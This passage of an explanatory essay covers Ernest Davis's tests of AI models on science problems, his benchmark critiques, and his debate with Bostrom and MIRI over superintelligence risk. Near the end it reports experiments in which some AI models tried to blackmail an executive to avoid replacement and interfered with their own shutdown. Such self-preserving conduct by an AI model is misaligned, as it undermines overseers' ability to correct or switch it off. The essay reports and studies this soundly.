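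In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering. The table compares the number of fully correct answers, using figures from Davis (2024), *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*.

| Problem set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha (2023) | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter (2023) | o1-preview (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
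| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-free | 53 | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 105 | 47 | 53 | 90 |

The figures for o1-preview may be slightly too high. Davis counts five wrong answers in the calculation-free set but lists six, and he describes slips in two numerical problems that he does not count as wrong. Even so, the share of correct answers rose from about half to more than four-fifths in just over a year. Davis now compared the system to a strong mathematics or physics student with access to Wikipedia and a calculator. He doubted that much of the improvement came from the problems having been online for a year.

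These results, which Davis collected himself, are the best evidence for Alexander's side of the argument. Most of the remaining errors involved space. In a problem about a pendulum whose cord is cut, the model's answer had the bob moving down when it was still swinging up. It also answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth.

Davis was especially interested in how o1-preview handled twelve questions about whether three cities, taken in order, run clockwise or anticlockwise. A person would picture a map. The model looked up each city's longitude x and latitude y and applied the "shoelace" formula for the area of a polygon:

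A = ½ Σ (xᵢyᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁yᵢ)

The sum takes the cities in order and returns to the first, and A is negative if the order is clockwise. For Caracas, Amarillo and Quebec, A is negative, which is correct. Davis tried three of the questions and, because the method was sound for all twelve, counted the other nine as correct. But the formula treats the earth as a flat map that ends in the middle of the Pacific, so he suggested that it would fail on a route from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth. He didn't run that test because it was not in the original set. As with the Winograd schemas, the model had reached the right answer by a method that did not require the ability Davis wanted to measure.

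Davis has also run many smaller tests. *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists his trials of machine translation, rhyme and metre, and pictures of objects with unusual parts. In July 2025 he repeated some of the picture experiments and tested three recent versions of ChatGPT on 20 handmade problems in high-school and introductory college mathematics.

### How many questions are enough?

Another complaint about these tests is that they are small and that the person who chose the questions already expected the machine to fail. Davis and Aaronson largely conceded this. They called their collection "unsystematic and arbitrary" and wrote that even a perfect score by one system and total failure by another would not show that the first was better in general. Davis was similarly careful about o1-preview's six right answers out of seven on the questions about distances to lakes and the like. Someone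 tossing a coin would do at least that well one time in sixteen:

P(6 or 7 right) = (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 1/16

But the number of questions a test needs depends on the size of the difference it must detect. When other researchers objected that the Winograd collection was too small, Davis and his co-authors replied that a sample of a hundred would be too small to call a close election but was plenty to distinguish people, who score about 95%, from programs that guess. A system with a true accuracy of 95% would almost never score 50 out of 100. This is a good answer for Winograd schemas, which at least share a common design. It doesn't help with a mixed collection of problems that one person thought up, because a statistical calculation can't show that those problems represent science or common sense as a whole.

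Larger benchmarks have other faults. Davis surveyed benchmarks for common sense in 2023, and his online collection listed 157 of them by the time of the paper on the Winograd challenge. His main complaint, which Cohn and Hernández-Orallo quote, was that most "involve substantial amounts of what is clearly common knowledge" and many include obscure facts from encyclopedias. By common knowledge he means facts that many people have learned, such as the name of a capital city. Common sense, as he defines it, is mostly about generalities, and nobody has to teach it in school. He and his co-authors also objected that nearly all the benchmarks avoid open-ended answers because such answers are hard to mark automatically.

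Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, checked the complaint about content. CommonsenseQA 2.0, a widely used benchmark, includes the question of whether electrons are smaller than mesons. Do and colleagues had three specialists label samples from this benchmark and from the original CommonsenseQA, and estimated that 56% of the questions in CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 27% in the original did not concern common sense. Language models scored 4 to 7 percentage points lower on the commonsense questions than on the others.

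Davis was therefore right about the contents of these two benchmarks, though the effect on the scores is modest. If 56% of the questions aren't commonsense questions and models do 4 to 7 points better on those, the overall score is roughly 2 to 4 points higher than the score on the commonsense questions alone.

### Olympiad medals and research mathematics

Davis spent much of 2025 writing about AI and mathematics. In February he and Marcus called AlphaGeometry2, a geometry system from Google DeepMind, an "impressive accomplishment" but wrote that there was "still a long path ahead". In April they published "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated". In July OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

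In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Davis and Marcus accepted that the results were impressive "without question". They found it much harder to judge what the results meant for the field, partly because neither company had explained much about how its system worked. They said some things may take years to know.

In February 2026, AI models solved more than half of ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In July 2025, it had still been reasonable to doubt that contest results would carry over to research, since Olympiad problems have known answers. Mathematicians chose the First Proof questions so that the answers were unlikely to be in the training data, which addresses one of Davis's usual objections.

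Bigger results followed. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. This old conjecture in algebra gives a condition under which a transformation built from polynomials should always be reversible. Roytburg (2026) reported on the reaction in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*.

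These results made the caution of the 2025 essays outdated within a year. They are weaker evidence against a longer article that Davis wrote for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in 2024. He argued that no AI system could reliably solve simple word problems that also need common sense, but he left open whether this would matter for research in pure mathematics. This weakness evidently did not prevent major discoveries. A counterexample to an algebraic conjecture can be checked line by line without any knowledge of the everyday world.

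Some mathematicians who use these systems have noticed the same unevenness that Davis and Aaronson found in GPT-4. Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich told Quanta Magazine that virtually no trained person would make so many basic errors while also producing subtle, original and correct ideas. He was describing the models of 2025 and early 2026. Davis has not published a comparable test of their successors, and as of May 2026 the latest experiments on his list of informal experiments were from July 2025.

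## How did Davis come to write about AI risk, and what did he argue?

Davis wrote about the limits of AI long before he wrote about its dangers. In 1987 he contributed a chapter called "Limits and Inadequacies in Artificial Intelligence" to *No Way*, a collection of essays on impossibility that his father edited with the physicist David Park. Other contributors wrote about mountaineering, medicine and poetry. In a 1987 review, Kirkus Reviews called the book "not a fruitful experiment" and blamed the vagueness of the word "impossible".

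Twenty-five years later, Davis accepted an invitation to write about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and keep improving so quickly that nobody can foresee what happens next. In the usual version, a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which then designs one better still. Davis's first reaction to the invitation was "I fervently pray that I don't live to see it."

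Davis wrote *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* in May 2012. His own copy is dated October 2013, and *ACM Ubiquity*, an online magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published it in October 2014. It was part of a symposium whose other essays, listed in Applied Abstractions' *ACM Ubiquity's Singularity Symposium* (2014), covered subjects such as human enhancement and whether computers compete with humanity.

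### A lunar eclipse one day and a solar eclipse the next

Davis argued that the singularity was not imminent because programs were still bad at things that people do without thinking. For example, one research program put photographed birds in the right category, such as duck or owl, only about 40% of the time. He granted that such comparisons might be unfair to machines, since bees judging people by their ability to find pollen would find them unimpressive. But most versions of the singularity involve great scientific and technological mastery, and he thought a machine was unlikely to achieve that without understanding the real world roughly as people do.

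To show what was missing, he gave three astronomy questions that Wolfram Alpha could not answer correctly: when the sun will next rise over the lunar crater Aristarchus, whether the sun or Sirius looks brighter to an astronomer near Polaris, and "Is there ever a lunar eclipse one day and a solar eclipse the next?" He and Aaronson later tested Wolfram Alpha together with GPT-4.

There never is. In a solar eclipse the moon is between the earth and the sun, and in a lunar eclipse the earth is between the sun and the moon. The moon takes about 29.5 days to go through all its phases, and it needs half of that time to get from one position to the other:

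29.5 days ÷ 2 ≈ 14.75 days

The two kinds of eclipse are therefore always at least about two weeks apart. Anyone who can picture how the three bodies move can work out that one day is far too short a gap, without looking up eclipse dates.

Wolfram Alpha could calculate how far Jupiter was from Mars on a given day in 1604. According to Davis, it also held all the information and formulas it needed for the eclipse question, but had no way to put them together. He presumed that its programmers could add the first two types of question in a few hours. The eclipse question was harder to automate because it is about every date. In logical notation, the correct answer is:

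¬∃d [LunarEclipse(d) ∧ SolarEclipse(d + 1)]

This means that a solar eclipse never occurs the day after a lunar eclipse. A program that can only calculate what is true on a particular day would have to check every future day. Davis meant the question to test whether a machine has the concepts that science requires. He wrote that, as far as anyone knew, a machine without the concepts to answer such questions could not understand science and would almost certainly be limited in designing technology.

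He saw little reason to believe that these limitations would last another couple of decades, and even less to believe that they would be overcome by then. He thought it very unlikely that any combination of computing power, "Big Data" and gradual improvements to existing techniques would bring radical change without a conceptual breakthrough. That forecast has done badly, because developers made much of the later progress by training larger models on more data. A defender could reply that new neural network designs were the breakthrough.

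Davis later gave up a related claim, that accuracy on vision and language tasks tends to level off well below human ability and then improves extremely slowly. Looking back on it after GPT-3 came out, he commented, "Oh well." He still thought that other parts of his article, including the astronomy questions, had "some more years or decades of life in them". He thought a language model was unlikely to find anything close to the answers in its training data. He also expected models to do badly on questions involving "ever" and "never".

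The first tests supported his view. In *"Calculation-Free" Science Problems*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) asked GPT-4 eight other questions about eclipses, each with eight possible answers. One asked what an astronaut on the near side of the moon would see when looking towards the earth during a lunar eclipse. The astronaut would see the earth's night side blocking the sun, but GPT-4 chose the sunlit side. It got two of the eight questions right in one set of trials and three in the other, while guessing would get one right on average. A year later, o1-preview answered most of the wider set of calculation-free questions correctly, so "decades" was probably too pessimistic for problems of this kind.

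### The review of *Superintelligence*

In the singularity article Davis asked how soon very intelligent machines might arrive, and said little about whether they would be dangerous. He took up that question after Andrew Sundstrom brought Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his attention. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, argues that a machine with human-level intelligence may quickly become far more intelligent than any person, take control of the world, and pursue a goal that leaves no room for people. The machine need not be malicious. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

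In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) praised the first three chapters of Bostrom's book as the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but he thought the rest, on dangers and strategies, had serious flaws. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published his review in January 2015. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for discussions. Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that shared many of Bostrom's worries.

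On 6 February 2015, MIRI published a reply by Rob Bensinger, *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (authorship confirmed in a note to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, 2019). Bensinger called Davis's review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's core assumptions that he had seen, but complained that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims.

### Can one number measure intelligence?

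Davis's first objection was that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. Bostrom describes its growth with the equation

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R, which he calls recalcitrance, is how strongly it resists improvement. Suppose the machine does the improving itself, so that O is proportional to its intelligence (O = kI), and suppose R stays the same. Then

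I(t) = I₀ e^(kt/R)

and intelligence grows exponentially from its starting value, I₀. Davis expected Bostrom to say that this was only a simplification. But he thought that important parts of the argument depended on it, especially the expectation that a machine would go from human to superhuman intelligence quickly. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, improving one of them may do little for the others, and there is no single I to put into the equation.

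Bensinger replied that Bostrom had called the equations illustrations and had said that one could represent intelligence in many dimensions. Bensinger preferred the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which does not rely on a general quantity called intelligence. In this version, if people can build systems that program better than they do, those systems may build still better programmers. If programming ability also correlates with various kinds of reasoning, those will improve too.

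This is a good reply, but the disagreement then depends on two factual questions, as Bensinger recognised. One is whether improvements in programming keep making the next improvement easier or repeatedly stall. The other is whether abilities such as strategy and persuasion improve along with programming or lag far behind. Davis's tests of GPT-4 gave him some support on the second question because its abilities were so uneven, though an uneven machine could still be very dangerous if it were good at the right things.

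### Elephants, mice and a million years of thinking

Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects the relation between a superintelligence and people to be like that between people and mice. Davis asked whether it might be more like the relation between an elephant and a mouse.

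Bostrom also says that making a machine of human intelligence faster and bigger could produce a superintelligence. Davis thought that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one does, given ten times as long.

MIRI's reply is at its strongest here. Bensinger argued that saving time is exactly the advantage Bostrom fears. Bostrom had written that a speed at least a million times that of the human brain is physically possible, partly because light travels more than a million times faster than signals between nerve cells. For a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person,

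1 hour × 1,000,000 ≈ 115 years of thinking

1 day × 1,000,000 ≈ 2,700 years of thinking

3 months × 1,000,000 = 250,000 years of thinking

Davis's comparison is true of what two machines can do eventually, but it doesn't account for a contest between them, in which a machine that needs a century to work out each move would not get the chance to make many.

The arithmetic covers only thinking, however. If developing a new drug takes two years of thought and three years of trials on patients, thinking a million times faster shortens the project from five years to about three, because the patients do not respond any sooner. Bensinger similarly conceded in a footnote that if a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, the time and materials needed to build it may matter more than how fast the machine thinks. People would then have a better chance of monitoring the machine.

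Davis's third objection was to what he called "virtual omnipotence". Bostrom writes that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts and pandemics, or at least keep them from threatening the species. Davis found these promises "messianic". He thought Bostrom placed essentially no limit on what a machine could do through intelligence alone, including outwitting eight billion people who did not want it to enslave them.

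Bensinger replied that a machine does not need to be omnipotent, since people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though people cannot do many things. He added that someone who travelled back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably become one of the richest and most powerful people alive. Davis used a similar example in 2019 to argue the opposite. He said that if a present-day genius turned up in a Neolithic village, the villagers could kill him however much he knew.

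The two stories differ in that Bensinger's traveller brings equipment, while Davis's genius seems to arrive with only what is in his head. A real system would probably fall somewhere in between, depending on how much money, machinery and access to other computers people had already given it. Davis's objection is therefore much weaker against a machine that people have connected to many other systems than against one that starts out isolated.

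### Admirable people, now dead

Bostrom thinks it is very hard to give a machine good values, partly because programmers must eventually express moral terms in computer code. Davis compared this argument to claims in the 1960s that machines could never be intelligent because all they do is manipulate registers. In his view, understanding ethics as people now understand it was "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need that understanding anyway to make sense of stories. Bostrom's superintelligence, supposedly a master manipulator, would need it too, because a machine that seemed completely amoral would have trouble winning anyone over. If a machine could understand human morality, Davis found it hard to see why making it follow that morality would be difficult.

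He suggested a minimum standard. The designers choose a collection of admirable dead people, have the machine learn about them from their biographies, and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." Davis joked that the people have to be dead because otherwise Bostrom would predict that the machine would manipulate their preferences. He thought the standard had the advantages of being easy to explain and resembling one way people acquire a moral sense. He meant it only to stop the machine from exterminating or enslaving people, not to guide everyday decisions or contribute to moral philosophy.

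Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence might discover a better morality than the one people have. Davis thought this unnecessary and very dangerous, since the machine might conclude that people deserved to be replaced by a worthier species. He would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out its own. The choice of 1700 is unfortunate, because many people admired at the time saw nothing wrong with slavery, so the standard depends heavily on whose morality is chosen.

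Bensinger's main answer was that a machine could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. He added that programmers who try to build in the standard before the machine is intelligent have to define ideas such as "preference" in code themselves, but if they wait and ask an intelligent machine to work out the standard, they need some reason to trust its answer. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that predicting what the dead would have disapproved of may be harder for a machine than taking over the economy, in which case the machine would become dangerous before the safeguard worked.

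Language models have since confirmed half of what Davis said. They gained a good working knowledge of everyday morality from training on human writing, without anyone having to define moral terms in code. But Bensinger was right that this does not settle how they will act. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies to work in a fictional firm that planned to replace them. Some of the models tried to blackmail an executive, and some wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical. The situations were artificial, and the researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use. The experiment is still direct evidence against the idea that a system that understands a moral rule will have little trouble following it.

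### The off switch and the case for stopping

Davis agreed that a general artificial intelligence could be dangerous and proposed some ordinary precautions. He wrote that conventional programs that engineers understand well should run power grids and nuclear weapons, and that no program should operate as if it could use the world's resources without limit to reach a goal. He also wanted every machine to have an off switch, and any machine with a tendency to preserve itself to have one it could not block. He thought this "very easily done". The builders would put a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that would respond to a signal by cutting the power or, more dramatically, setting off a small grenade.

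In MIRI's reply, Bensinger mentioned shutdown buttons only briefly, writing that they would have to be combined with a solution to corrigibility, the problem of how to build a system that accepts correction from the people in charge of it. In 2019 Davis added two exceptions: switching a machine off may be too disruptive if, for example, the power grid depends on it, and malicious people may deliberately build machines that nobody can turn off.

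In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI, published a test in which some OpenAI models sometimes interfered with a shutdown procedure even after being told to allow it. The procedure was ordinary software that the models could reach, whereas Davis had specified a device that the machine could not reach, so the test does not refute his claim. It does suggest that designers cannot rely on a system to allow its own shutdown. Davis's design also suits a robot better than a language model, which has no body to put the device in and may be running on many computers at once. People can still cut the power to those computers, but many other users may depend on them, and Davis's first exception would then apply.

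The review also contains a more radical proposal, which its critics mostly overlooked. Davis had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research "far short of human intelligence". He compared them to the Asilomar guidelines of 1975, with which biologists limited their own experiments on recombinant DNA. He rejected Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, so that the only task is to give it good values. On this point he was more restrictive than many of the people he was criticising. He added that such limits would not need to affect AI research in the foreseeable future. That reassurance is out of date now that AI systems are proving new results in mathematics, but the case for restrictions does not depend on it.

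### One chance in a hundred

In August 2019 Robert Long interviewed Davis for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI. Long (2019), in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*, explains that the group was collecting arguments from people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. Davis put the probability that autonomous AI would be one of the world's major problems within the next two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. If the risk were the same every year, that would be

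1 − 0.99^(1/200) ≈ 0.00005

or about one chance in 20,000 a year. He also said he would be surprised if AI reached human ability across the board within fifty years.

He was much more worried about misuse. He thought it fairly likely that people would use AI destructively and cause serious harm, and he considered cybercrime, fake news and autonomous weapons more urgent than the work of AI safety researchers, which he admitted he had not followed closely. He also thought there were some machines nobody should build. Cheap self-reproducing robots might spread like rabbits in Australia, even without any intelligence. Conscious machines would raise the question of whether it was ethical to turn them off.

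When Long asked what would change his mind, Davis said that startling progress towards broad understanding would shorten his timeline and make the safety problem harder. He said he would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it. Language models can now do this with stories, and can do much else, so by his own account he has reason to expect human-level AI sooner than he did. He would also reconsider if some kinds of AI system turned out to have an inherent tendency to pursue purposes of their own, which he thought "wildly unlikely". The experiments of 2025 make that idea harder to dismiss, though they are not enough to establish an inherent tendency.

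*Rebooting AI* came out the following month. Davis told Long that its chapter on trust set out at length the views he and Marcus shared. The book, as quoted in Prometheus Root's *Rebooting AI*, says their biggest fear was that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp", not that machines would turn people into paperclips. The publisher's description, Penguin Random House's *Rebooting AI*, says people won't need to worry about "machine overlords" if they are wise along the way.

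Common sense is central to this argument. Davis told Long that a machine with common sense would realise there was no point in turning the world into paperclips, or in committing mass murder to fetch the milk. Common sense would prevent accidents in which a machine misunderstands what somebody wants, which are a large part of what Davis worries about. It would not help with a machine that knows what people want but does something else, the case Bensinger had raised four years earlier.

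Davis has since focused mostly on more immediate risks. In January 2024, according to his vita, he gave a talk called "The Short Term Risks of Artificial Intelligence". Around the same time, he reviewed books on the electronic surveillance of truck drivers, facial recognition, and Silicon Valley's political power.
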